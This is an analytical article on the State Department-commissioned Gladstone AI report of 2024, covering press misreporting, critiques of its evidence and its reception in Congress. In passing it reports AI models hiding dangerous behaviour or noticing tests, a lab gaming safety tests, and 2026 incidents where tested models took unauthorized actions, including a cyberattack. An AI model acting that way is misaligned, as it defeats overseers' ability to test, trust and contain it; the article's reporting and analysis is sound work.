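As other outlets repeated the story, they made the warning sound more certain and its source more official. TIME wrote that AI "could, in the worst case," cause an extinction-level threat. The Daily Mail wrote in its headline that AI "poses" one. The entertainment site Giant Freakin Robot titled its article *Extinction Level Threat From AI Confirmed By Government Report* (2024). The article correctly described a commissioned report that suggested a possible danger, but someone who read only the headline would have thought that the government had investigated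 the threat and found it to be real.

The Daily Mail also made mistakes in the body of its article. It presented Edouard Harris's remark to TIME about how hard it was to recommend outlawing open weights as a remark about the controls on computer chips. It also inserted the words "weaponized AI" into a quotation that, in TIME, was about systems that might be uncontrollable, not weaponization.

On Tuesday the Miami radio station WIOD published a short item, *State Dept* (2024), that combined several of these problems. Its headline begins "State Dept: AI Poses 'Extinction-Level' Threat," and its text says the department itself "compiled" the report. It presents a line about "emergency powers" as the report's advice, but the line matches the Daily Mail's headline almost word for word. It also quotes a sentence about licensing as the report's, although the sentence is Perrigo's. It does not mention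 Gladstone AI or the disclaimer.

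## Did the report speak for the State Department?

The State Department did not compile the report, although WIOD claimed it had, and did not present its warning as the government's own. In a notice on the first page, Harris and colleagues described the document as "produced for review by" the department and stated that their views did not reflect those of the department or the US government.

Officials added very little to Gladstone's own notice, which had already made clear that the report did not represent the views of the US government. TIME asked the department for comment several times before publishing its exclusive and got no reply. An unnamed official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report, and stressed that it did not represent the government's views.

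The White House's reply to CNN was no more specific. Robyn Patterson called Biden's executive order the "most significant action any government in the world has taken" on AI, nearly the same claim Biden had made when he signed it, and called for bipartisan legislation. In the remarks that Egan quoted, Patterson did not mention the report or any of its proposals, so a member of Congress could not tell from them whether the White House wanted a licensing agency or a limit on training.

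Reporters had several chances to ask the department about the Gladstone report, but nobody did at the press briefing on 11 March, the day it came out. Spokesperson Matthew Miller took questions at the briefing, which lasted more than an hour and is transcribed in Rev's *Department of State Daily Press Briefing 3/11/24* (2024). It opened with the department's budget request, and Deputy Secretary of State Rich Verma listed digital and emerging technology among the priorities. AI came up only when Paloma Adams-Allen of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) listed AI specialists among the staff the agency wanted to hire.

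Nobody raised the report at Miller's next two briefings either, on Tuesday and Thursday, according to the State Department's transcripts, *U.S. Department Press Briefing* (2024) and *Department Press Briefing* (2024). Most of the questions were about the war in Gaza and the crisis in Haiti, where the prime minister had just agreed to step down. Miller therefore did not have to say at those briefings whether the department agreed with any of the report, though the lack of questions doesn't show what officials thought of it.

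### What the disclaimer means

Notices like Gladstone's are routine. Contractors who write studies for USAID have long used almost the same wording, including the phrase "produced for review by". The usual version says that the authors' views "do not necessarily reflect" those of the agency, so the agency may still agree with them. Gladstone left out "necessarily", but this is poor evidence of what officials thought, even though the literal meaning is that the department disagreed with the authors. The notice is dated 26 February, the day the plan was delivered, so Gladstone probably wrote it before anyone at the department had reviewed the finished plan.

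The notice makes Gladstone responsible for the contents, including any wrong figures or unlawful proposals. It also means other governments cannot treat the plan as American policy, which matters to the State Department because the report proposes a new treaty and export controls that would affect allies.

The notice does not show whether officials found the analysis convincing. The department's decision to pay for the study shows that it considered the subject worth studying, but it made that decision more than a year before it could read the conclusions.

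The department's statement on the Gladstone report was neutral in the same way as Miller's answer about Israeli elections at Thursday's briefing. Senator Chuck Schumer had called that day for new elections in Israel, and reporters asked whether the administration agreed. Miller said that Schumer spoke for himself. When pressed for a yes or no, he replied that it was "just not a position that we have taken."

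Miller also showed that the department can easily endorse someone else's words. Asked whether the war might turn a generation against Israel and the United States, he pointed to recent testimony by the Director of National Intelligence and said that the State Department would "wholeheartedly endorse" it. No official is on record saying anything similar about Gladstone's plan in the week it came out.

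Jeremie Harris's explanation of why agencies commission such work fits this reading. He told VentureBeat that the government was short of expertise and that the department had wanted "a neutral source of expert technical analysis." He said that Gladstone had no ties to organizations with a stake in the result. An agency that wants independent analysis cannot dictate the conclusions, so it has good reason not to endorse them in advance.

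Harris had an interest in presenting his firm as neutral. VentureBeat's reporter thought it strange that Beall's political action committee launched on the same day as a report that seemed non-political. Harris replied that the committee operated independently of Gladstone and that Gladstone had no part in the timing.

A more basic problem with calling the report neutral technical analysis is that much of it recommends new laws and a new agency. An AI expert can tell Congress what a model might be able to do, but whether the government should license the companies that build such models is a political choice that technical knowledge alone cannot settle.

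Legislators could get the department's own view of AI from its officials. Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, and Matthew Graviss, the chief data and AI officer, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 15 November 2023. Fick told the senators that AI was "transforming every aspect of our foreign policy," according to The Foreign Service Journal's *State Officials Talk AI on the Hill* (2024). The committee's official record, *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2023), includes both men's prepared statements. Officials who testify in this way speak for the department, and senators can hold the administration to their answers, whereas the Harris brothers could speak only for Gladstone.

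### Headlines that credited the government

Adding the word "commissioned" was enough to make a headline accurate. CNN wrote of a "State Dept.-commissioned report," and Common Dreams also used the word, as did the Future of Life Institute in the post that Common Dreams reproduced.

Other outlets were less careful. The Daily Mail's headline credited the warning to a "State Department report", which suggests that the department wrote the report. The first bullet point below the headline correctly called it a "State Department-commissioned study", and the opening sentence correctly called it a "State Department-funded study".

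The web address of an article on TweakTown, a technology news site, includes the words "US government warns," probably taken from the headline. The article first correctly describes the report as "commissioned by the US State Department," but by the third paragraph calls it "The US State Department report." Anyone who started reading there would have had no reason to think a private company wrote it.

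This matters in Congress because a warning from the department would have backing that Gladstone could not provide. The department normally clears its position on major legislation with the White House and other interested agencies before taking it, and can then send officials to defend it at hearings. A senator who proposed a licensing agency on the department's advice would know that the administration supported the idea and that specialists in several agencies had probably looked for problems with it.

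A senator who proposed the same agency on Gladstone's advice could rely only on the report's evidence and arguments, and the senator's staff would have to judge whether these were good enough. An aide who instead wrote in a memo that the State Department wanted to ban large training runs would have been wrong, and an opponent could have found that out by calling the department.

The department had not rejected the report either. The official who spoke to CNN distanced the government from it but, as far as Egan reported, did not dispute any of its findings.

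### The advisory board's report of November 2023

Four months before the Gladstone report came out, the department released another report on AI by outside experts, the members of its International Security Advisory Board (ISAB). The board is a standing panel that gives the department independent advice on arms control, nonproliferation and the security aspects of new technologies (State Department, 2024). It works under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs such panels. It sends its recommendations to the Secretary of State through the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security, who also oversees ISN, the bureau that commissioned the Gladstone report.

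Bonnie Jenkins, then the under secretary, had asked the board for the study, according to ExecutiveGov. Its subject was how AI and related technologies affect arms control, nonproliferation and verification, the work of checking that countries keep their agreements. The department released the study on 16 November 2023, the day after Fick and Graviss testified.

According to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023), the board found in its 68-page document that AI could help the United States detect and deter hostile nuclear weapons programs early, but was also "likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development." The board also made recommendations on autonomous weapons, supply chains and exports, human rights, and the use of AI in intelligence work.

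The board and Gladstone both worried that AI would make it easier to build weapons of mass destruction, but they asked for different things. The board was advising the department on arms control and nonproliferation, which are already the department's job. Gladstone's main proposals were for Congress and would have put AI developers under a new regulator.

ISAB also had much closer ties to the department. An under secretary oversaw its work and had requested this study, and the department announced the result. Gladstone was a contractor and published its plan on its own website.

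Even so, the board's report also has a disclaimer that its views "do not represent official positions or policies" of the department or any other part of the government. The International Security Advisory Board's *Report on Deterrence in a World of Nuclear Multipolarity* (2023), which dates from the same autumn and has nothing to do with Gladstone, contains the same sentence word for word. This is strong evidence that such notices are standard wording and that officials do not add them to distance themselves from a particular report.

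Journalists could also be unclear about this report's status. Nextgov's headline ended with "State report warns," although the article's first sentence correctly credited an advisory board. The board's report, which senators later cited, was advice to the department from outside experts, as was Gladstone's.

### Did the bureau add AI to its list?

ISN had sought the report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored. That decision would be a better guide to the department's view than any disclaimer, because officials would have made it after reading the plan. The department did not answer TIME's question about the decision. The official's statement to CNN, as Egan reported it, did not address the decision, and neither did Miller in his three briefings, so it was still not public in the week the report came out.

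The bureau's grants for AI work later in 2024 suggest that the answer was yes in practice, but officials can fund work on a risk without formally listing it.

Even a formal endorsement would have committed the State Department to very little of Gladstone's plan. The department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation could decide on its own to monitor AI, but it had no power to license AI developers or forbid them to train a model.

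## What did critics and supporters say about the report's evidence?

The State Department took no position on the Gladstone report, so readers had to judge its evidence themselves. Much of the report's case that AI is dangerous came from public arguments already familiar to people who followed AI. The new evidence came from private conversations with employees of the leading AI companies, including a small poll in which researchers put the chance of an AI disaster in 2024 at between 4% and 20%.

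### What lab employees told the authors

Jeremie Harris told TIME that Gladstone had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their companies were on a safe course. He said many kept quiet in public because they would probably lose their influence over later decisions if they spoke out. The authors did not name the employees or their labs.

One employee complained of a "lax approach to safety" at a lab that did not want to slow down. Another said their lab expected to build AGI soon but had no adequate means of containing it. Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* discusses a further account, in which a major lab tested newly improved AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) without monitoring or controls, although its staff did not fully understand what the agents could do. Mowshowitz thought the test was probably not very risky at the time but set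 a bad precedent.

The authors wrote that many technical staff privately thought their labs could not withstand a sustained theft attempt by a skilled attacker. They concluded that such attempts would probably succeed unless the government helped the labs directly, and that some might already have succeeded. Edouard Harris added in his launch thread on Twitter that people at one lab had a running joke that, because its security was so bad, the lab was doing more to advance the AI of America's adversaries than the adversaries were.

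The last group of claims concerned safety tests. A person with "direct knowledge" of one lab's practices believed the lab was gaming the tests. The authors warned that when developers tailor a model to pass a test, teaching the model to hide a dangerous behavior is easier than removing the behavior.

### The estimates of 4% to 20%

The poll was very small. Edouard Harris wrote in his thread that the authors had "quietly polled a handful" of frontier AI researchers in December 2023. According to Krietzberg, Harris later gave the number as "5-10" and said that the 20% answer was somewhat out of line with the others, and that the people working on the most advanced systems gave the higher numbers. With so few respondents, that pattern depends heavily on who the authors counted as working on the most advanced systems.

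The report described the estimates as informal and probably subject to significant bias, as Egan reported for CNN. One likely source of bias is how the authors met their respondents. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that they already knew the field's main contributors and had spoken to many of them personally, and that friends at the labs had helped shape their views since 2020. Researchers willing to discuss catastrophe with a firm known to worry about it may well have been more worried than their colleagues.

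It is also unclear what the researchers thought they were estimating. According to Egan, the authors asked them about the chance that an AI incident could lead to "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. According to Harris's thread, the authors asked about the chance of ending up "on a path to" a catastrophic AI outcome during that year. The second question is much broader, because a decision in 2024 might put the world on such a path years before anything visibly went wrong.

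Even the narrower wording is vague. Mowshowitz pointed out that an election result can have global and irreversible effects, and wondered whether an AI campaign that swung an election would count. He preferred a definition, which he attributed to Anthropic, of at least a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage. Using that definition, he put his own estimate near the bottom of the range.

No such disaster happened in 2024, but that is weak evidence about whether the estimates were reasonable. The chance of a year without one was 96% if the true risk was 4%, and 80% if it was 20%. Someone who began the year thinking the two figures were equally likely to be right should still have given the 20% figure a probability of about 45% at the end. Someone who began by weighing 20% equally against no risk at all should have ended at about 44%. The evidence is weaker still if the researchers heard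 Harris's broader wording.

Larger surveys have also found substantial concern, though over much longer periods. As Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026), the typical respondent to a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question specified losing control of AI. For its 2023 survey, the group invited researchers who had published at six venues, and 15% responded, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Those who didn't respond might have answered differently, but the group at least disclosed whom it asked and how many replied.

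Forecasters can also make the questions more precise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about specific outcomes, such as financial losses from cybercrime, and tied many questions to particular scenarios for AI progress. Gladstone's poll did neither, and the report would have been little weaker without it.

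### A sympathetic reader's objection

Mowshowitz criticized the report's use of interviews, although he believed most of its claims about the labs. He noted that the alarming quotations about the labs' lack of preparation came from only three of about 200 people. A skeptic could reasonably assume that these were the three most worried people, each describing their greatest fear. If the rest thought everything was fine, the picture would not be very frightening. He wanted to know what percentage of the people interviewed thought their lab was unprepared.

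The executive summary doesn't show how common alarming accounts were among the lab employees interviewed. Harris and colleagues listed the groups they had spoken to, but not how many people came from each, how they chose them, or how many held a given view. The total of 200 is therefore not much help, since it includes many people who had probably never seen inside a lab. Three alarming accounts would represent 10% of the lab employees if 30 were interviewed, but only 3% if 100 were.

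A later study interviewed far fewer people than Gladstone did but was more open about its methods. *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives the months of the interviews and some of the institutions involved. It also gives the number of researchers interviewed (25), so readers can tell how large a group the findings describe.

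The lack of numbers matters more for some of Gladstone's claims than for others. One truthful witness is enough to establish that a lab tested agents without monitoring them, although outsiders cannot check the account and no lab can rebut an accusation against an unnamed company. But quotations, however striking, cannot show that such worries are common among lab staff.

The authors defended their evidence by saying they had looked for other opinions. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that they had interviewed people skeptical of AI risk and, at the labs, had talked to executives and the teams that make models more capable, as well as safety staff. Edouard Harris wrote that they had started out looking for reasons to change their minds and had found the opposite. These statements make it less likely that they spoke only to worried people, but don't show how they chose which accounts to publish.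 They had also been warning officials about these risks since 2021, so they were hardly neutral when the project began.

Mowshowitz concluded that the report failed to make a case that should persuade an informed skeptic. He already assumed that some people in the labs were alarmed, so a few more quotations gave him no reason to change his mind. He had heard from other sources that many lab employees shared these concerns, but he thought the report did not prove it. The report cited the prominent researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng as doubters of existential risk and replied that many other mainstream researchers disagreed with them. Mowshowitz saw this as only one set of authorities against another.

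He did think the report could be useful to people new to the subject, who might feel freer to take the risks seriously after reading about them in a government-backed document. Many congressional offices were new to the subject in 2024, so the report might have persuaded people there because the government had paid for it rather than because its evidence was strong.

The report acknowledged the limits of its case for loss of control. Krietzberg quoted its statement that there was "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, although the report said there was none that it would behave safely either. The report relied on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, an approach it said had "significant limitations." It also warned that companies predicting AGI within a few years might have reasons to exaggerate.

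### Reactions from industry, researchers and advocates

Most of the other critics responded in a sentence or two on social media. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, pointed to Edouard Harris's past writing on LessWrong, where people often discuss AI catastrophe. According to VentureBeat, Harris had called the "paperclip maximizer" a "very deep and interesting question." The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Harris's writing is relevant to how the authors might have selected and interpreted their interviews, but it is not evidence that any employee's account was false.

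Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment directly but told VentureBeat that another person's post summed up his view. VentureBeat interpreted the post as a criticism of the survey as unscientific, and quoted a reply that a Twitter poll would be more representative. This is a fair criticism of the 4% to 20% range, but it doesn't affect the report's accounts of security and testing, which didn't depend on the survey. Cohere develops language models, so Gomez had a commercial interest in how the government regulated them.

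In response to TIME's coverage, William Falcon, who runs the open source AI company Lightning AI, said it was "very silly" to claim that open source AI would cause an extinction-level event. He thought closed AI was more likely to cause one. TIME had not said that open source AI would cause human extinction. Falcon's view of closed AI was closer to the report than he may have realized, since most of the report's evidence about loss of control came from companies that keep their best models closed.

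Other critics objected that the report based its case on AGI, which did not exist. Krietzberg called this a glaring hole in the report and wrote that researchers considered the apparent intelligence of language models a mirage. That objection has weakened. Nolan reported in September 2026 that one of OpenAI's models had made a mathematical breakthrough and that models under test had hacked into real companies. Neither event proves that AGI is near or that people would lose control of it, but the systems can plainly do much more than imitate intelligence.

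The data scientist David Bader disagreed with the authors mainly about urgency, telling Krietzberg that "we do have some time to think about it." He supported their proposal to protect the AI supply chain, partly because it could improve security at the labs. But he thought officials should also deal with present harms such as biased algorithms and deepfakes, and he doubted that any government could fully control the technology. As Mowshowitz summarized it, the authors' answer to the worry about present harms was that the government can and should address both those harms and the risks in the report.

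The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* was much more hostile. It described a group of "new age ideologues" who believed that AI would become conscious and wipe out humanity. The Gladstone report's argument depends on a machine that pursues the wrong goal very effectively, whether or not it is conscious.

Supporters mostly praised the report for demanding action and said little about its evidence. Control AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, told Krietzberg that it was heartening to see the subject taken seriously at a high level. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, a nonprofit concerned with AI companies' use of creative work, called the report "extremely important" because it urged the government to act fast. The LessWrong user who posted *AI Safety Action Plan* after skimming the report thought it looked "pretty great". In its launch-day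 post in Common Dreams, the Future of Life Institute wrote that the report had "identified" the risks, and did not mention the anonymous sources or the authors' doubts.

Free-market policy analysts were more likely than any of these critics to influence Republican offices. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, one of the best known, does not appear to have published a response to the report. His general position is clear from a 2025 House hearing, where he said that the United States would not have come to lead in digital technology if state agencies had licensed every aspect of computing (Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). He credited Congress with letting the technology be "born free" in the 1990s.

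Thierer was arguing against a patchwork of state rules, but the same reasoning applies to a federal licensing agency. A legislator who accepts it could believe every one of Gladstone's anonymous sources and still reject the plan, because licensing would do more harm than careless labs. The argument is much less convincing if advanced AI could escape its developers' control, because the computers of the 1990s posed no such danger. But Gladstone admitted that it had less direct evidence for this risk than for any other part of its case.

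### How the claims about the labs have held up

The report's claim that lab employees were worried has gained the most support. In May 2024, two months after the report came out, Jan Leike resigned as a leader of OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. In July 2026, lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Akrolsmir's (2026) saved copy of the signatory list shows 1,134 people, 867 of them named. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, noted that the signatories included chief scientists and company founders.

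These employees said in public something close to what Gladstone's sources had said in private. Because they chose to sign, the list can't show what share of all lab staff agreed with them, and it isn't direct evidence of opinion in 2023. But it makes it hard to believe that concern is limited to a few unusually anxious people.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said its staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first." Nolan reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, supported him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Jeremie Harris had similarly told TIME in 2024 that the most knowledgeable people were often the most worried. Coxon also complained that OpenAI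 staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, which suggests that concern varies a good deal between labs.

The claim about weak containment gained support in 2026, when models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally took unauthorized actions outside the tests, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Both developers paused some training while they investigated. The incidents show that major labs have failed to contain systems well short of the AGI that worried Gladstone's source, though they don't confirm the earlier story about unmonitored agents. Executives at both companies say that more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. If that continues, it would count against the report's claim that AI becomes harder to control as it improves, although Nolan noted that the failures of stronger models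 can do more damage.

Evidence on theft is harder to assess. The Harris brothers made stronger claims that June in an interview with The Washington Times (2024), where Edouard said that American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis." They described researchers working on their laptops in coffee shops, and a security official who saw no sign of Chinese theft because no similar models had appeared in China. The brothers thought this reasoning was naive, since a spy would not advertise a stolen model. Mowshowitz had also noticed that no stolen model had surfaced, but he doubted that every thief could have kept one secret and guessed that nobody had yet made a serious attempt.

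Google DeepMind told the newspaper that it took security seriously but did not address the specific stories. The State Department called Gladstone's work "just one of many sources" it might use, and noted that experts disagreed about how serious and urgent the risks were.

Others with knowledge of the labs have since agreed that security was poor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the *Lock Down the Labs* section of Situational Awareness that the industry protected its secrets no better than ordinary business software. Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, said that security experts at major labs had told him China had probably penetrated them already, according to Rodriguez. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, August 2025) still described the most advanced American research as critically vulnerable to theft and sabotage. Gladstone itself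 reached a similar conclusion in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), after interviewing more than 100 specialists, but this is not independent confirmation of its earlier finding.

A criminal case provides firmer evidence of one theft. In March 2024, days before the Gladstone report came out, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers. A jury convicted him in January 2026. His case shows that an insider could take valuable AI secrets from a leading company, though the files covered computing infrastructure rather than model weights.

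The accusation that a lab gamed its safety tests has gained the least support. None of the employees Nolan quoted mentioned it, and outsiders have little to investigate without the lab's name. The report's related warning, that a model might recognize a test and behave differently, had some public support from the start. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Opus, released a week before the report, had already shown signs of noticing when someone was testing it.

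## Did members of Congress and their staff cite the report?

No member of Congress appears to have publicly mentioned the Gladstone report. Five web searches combined Gladstone's name with congressional hearings, members' press releases and reports by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members and their staff. None found a member who mentioned the report. The searches did not cover the Congressional Record (the official account of debates in both chambers), members' letters or staff accounts, which could still contain a citation.

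The report is also awkward to search for. Searches for "Harris", the surname of two of its authors, bring up Vice President Kamala Harris and David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who testified to senators about AI in September 2024. "AI Action Plan" now usually means the plan that the Trump administration published in July 2025, and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) used the phrase that way when preparing for a hearing on that plan. "The State Department's AI report" could also mean the one by the department's International Security Advisory Board (ISAB).

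### The hearing ten days after the launch

On 21 March 2024 a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on President Biden's executive order on AI. Its chair, the South Carolina Republican Nancy Mace, said Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report to the government "appears to be executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal." Gladstone had named the same law as a possible basis for much stricter temporary rules, but nobody mentioned its report in almost an hour and a half of discussion, according to the transcript (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024).

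Members cited other sources. Mace cited a letter in which twenty state attorneys general argued that the reporting rules had no legal basis. She also quoted John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who thought the information companies gave the government could become a "target list" for foreign spies and hackers. Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited the intelligence agencies' assessment of worldwide threats and recent testimony by the FBI director, both about foreign interference in elections. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, quoted witnesses from an earlier hearing.

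The members' worries also differed from Gladstone's. Democrats talked mostly about discrimination, deepfakes and elections, and Republicans about presidential power and competition with China. Mace used the word "catastrophic," but she was describing what losing the lead in AI to China could do to American military preparedness. Nobody discussed an AI system escaping its developers' control.

A Democrat could have cited the report as evidence that the executive order was needed. Mace was looking for examples of overreach and could have pointed out that a study paid for by Biden's State Department recommended licenses and criminal penalties for AI developers. Her fellow South Carolina Republican William Timmons asked who had written the order and which outside groups were involved, because he suspected that people with an interest in regulation had helped. Three of the four witnesses came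 from organizations that favor light regulation, and none of them brought up Gladstone's plan in the discussion either.

The simplest explanation is that these members were not thinking about the report. They were also a poor audience for its technical proposals. Timmons, who has a master's degree in cybersecurity, complained about the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, saying, "I do not think the American people have any idea what that means." Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, feared that Congress would regulate something it did not understand, and said he did not understand it himself. Gladstone's plan would have required Congress to write several such thresholds into law or let an agency set them.

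### The four senators' letter

A letter from four senators the next month is a better test, because they were looking for evidence of catastrophic risk. On 16 April, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King wrote to the Senate AI working group. They asked the group to include the most extreme risks in its plans for legislation, and attached a proposal for federal oversight of the most advanced models. None of the letter's 28 footnotes cites Gladstone.

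The senators listed government bodies, including the Departments of Defense and State, that had warned about AI's risks to national security, such as the development of biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. For the State Department's warning, footnote 8 cites the ISAB's report of November 2023, though readers who remembered the headlines from March might have assumed that the senators meant the Gladstone report.

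Timing probably explains much of the omission. Many of the letter's footnotes give the date when someone last checked an online source. Fourteen of them, including footnote 8, say February 2024, before the Gladstone report was public. None gives a later month, although five say only "2024" and eight have no date. The senators' staff seem to have collected most of their evidence before they could have read the report.

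Another footnote supports this explanation. The senators cited the 2023 edition of the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, although the 2024 edition came out on 11 March, the same day as the Gladstone report. They had no obvious reason to prefer the old edition, so their staff had probably finished the footnotes by then and did not update them.

Still, the staff had five weeks to add one more source. People drafting a letter about catastrophic AI risk had probably seen some of the press coverage, and they may have decided that the report added little. The letter covers only four kinds of weapons, so loss of control, which is half of Gladstone's case, was outside its scope.

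The senators already had plenty of evidence on weapons. Five of their footnotes cite testimony at congressional hearings. At one hearing, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory had warned that a small group working in secret could use AI to develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. At another, Jeff Alstott had testified about extreme national security risks from advanced models, and the senators cited that hearing to support the point that the government might lack the authority to respond. They also used studies from the RAND Corporation and Carnegie Mellon University. The new material in Gladstone's report was mostly anonymous accounts from lab employees about security and containment.

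The senators are less likely to have left the report out because of its disclaimer. The ISAB's report had a similar disclaimer, and the senators still credited its warning to the State Department. They also went beyond official sources, citing in one footnote an article on the website Outrider whose author had persuaded a chatbot to give instructions for building a dirty bomb.

### The Senate roadmap and the House task force

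The four senators wrote to the Senate AI working group, which had also gathered much of its evidence before the Gladstone report came out. One of the group's Insight Forums, in December 2023, was called "Risk, Alignment and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios." The group had therefore already heard from experts on the report's main subject when it published its policy roadmap in May 2024.

The Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* took its best-known number from a different outside report. The roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense, a figure from the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The four senators cited the same report in their letter. An outside study can clearly stay useful to Congress for years, but Congress had created this commission by law in 2018, whereas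 the executive branch had commissioned Gladstone's report.

According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, the roadmap and the material published with it mentioned existential risk, the danger that Gladstone stressed most, only once. That passage described some participants in one forum as "quite concerned" about severe harm and others as more optimistic. The group had also heard from skeptics, including Christina Montgomery of IBM, who told one of the forums that she did not consider AI an existential risk and that the country did not need a licensing system.

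The House's bipartisan task force on AI, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, had more time to take the Gladstone report into account. It published its own report in December 2024, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The task force wanted a "flexible sectoral regulatory framework," as quoted in Fox News' *Government officials weigh benefits and risks of artificial intelligence*. A sectoral approach leaves most regulation to the agencies that already oversee particular industries, while Gladstone wanted one new agency for advanced AI.

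That difference doesn't show that the task force considered and rejected Gladstone's plan. Many companies and policy analysts favored the sectoral approach, so members could have chosen it without hearing of Gladstone. The web searches for Gladstone's name did not turn up the task force's report or the roadmap, but such searches can easily miss a footnote in a long document.

### What worried members gave as their reasons

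Lieu was one of the members most likely to take an interest in the report. He has a degree in computer science, and in May 2023, more than nine months before the Gladstone report came out, he signed a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In a June 2024 interview with Roll Call, he said he was still worried, but he did not name any report as a source.

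Lieu also told Roll Call that he and his colleagues were still trying to work out how to stop AI from giving people instructions for better chemical or biological weapons. "We're still gathering data and trying to explore," he said. Gladstone's proposals had been public for about three months by then, but if Lieu had read them, he did not treat the question as settled.

In a similar interview with Roll Call, Romney said that the United States had done nothing to restrict uses of AI that could have "existential, or health, or other serious consequences," and that he and others wanted to change this. He didn't name a source either. Both men may have said more than the reporter printed, so their silence is weak evidence by itself. But the article, written on this subject for a publication about Congress, didn't mention Gladstone either. It instead cited the 2023 statement and a recent report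 by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

A year later another member used a film to warn about China's efforts to build AGI. At a House hearing on 25 June 2025, the Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* (1999) and described its AI army as having "broken loose from human control," which is very close to Gladstone's second category of risk. Mark Beall, who co-wrote the Gladstone report, was a witness that day.

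### Official warnings and insiders' testimony

Committees could cite government agencies, which carried more authority than a film. The House Homeland Security Committee held a hearing on 22 May 2024 about using AI to protect the country. Its chairman, Mark Green, a Tennessee Republican, quoted a warning about hackers testing AI-developed malware from the 2024 threat assessment by the Department of Homeland Security, which his committee oversees. The four senators had used the same assessment in April.

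The transcript's contents page lists only one document that a member added to the record, a February Wired article submitted by Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat (the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Advancing Innovation (AI)* (2025)). According to The Washington Times (2024), members discussed holding town hall meetings with technology experts to understand AI better before writing rules for it.

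By September the Senate had a much better source on the labs than Gladstone's anonymous interviews. The Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, led by Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, invited four people who had worked at or helped govern leading technology companies to a hearing. It was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Blumenthal's office.

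William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, testified under oath that there were long periods when he or hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said there was at least a 10% chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years, and that many people inside OpenAI talked about similar possibilities.

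These claims are very similar to what Gladstone had reported in March, but Saunders gave his name, identified the company and answered senators' questions. Neither he nor anyone else at the hearing appears to have mentioned the Gladstone report, based on the transcript in Tech Policy Press (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). Saunders had no need to, since he was describing what he had seen himself.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also used other sources. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she argued that many leading figures in AI considered it extremely dangerous, and cited public remarks by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, had put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at between 10% and 25%. Gladstone's small poll of lab researchers would have added little to these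 remarks, because its respondents were anonymous.

The senators also cited named sources. Blumenthal read out part of the statement Jan Leike posted when he resigned from OpenAI in May. On the dangers to children, Blumenthal cited a report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and a survey by Thorn, a group that fights child exploitation. He and Hawley had proposed licensing AI developers before the Gladstone report came out.

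### Unread, unnecessary or avoided?

Some members surely never read the report. Its full text was long, and readers had to request it from Gladstone. Members rely on their staff to choose what they see, and in March 2024 they were also occupied with government funding and the war in Gaza. Toner told the senators in September that policy discussions still often treated AGI as "a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy." People who saw it that way would have had little reason to finish a report whose argument depended on AGI.

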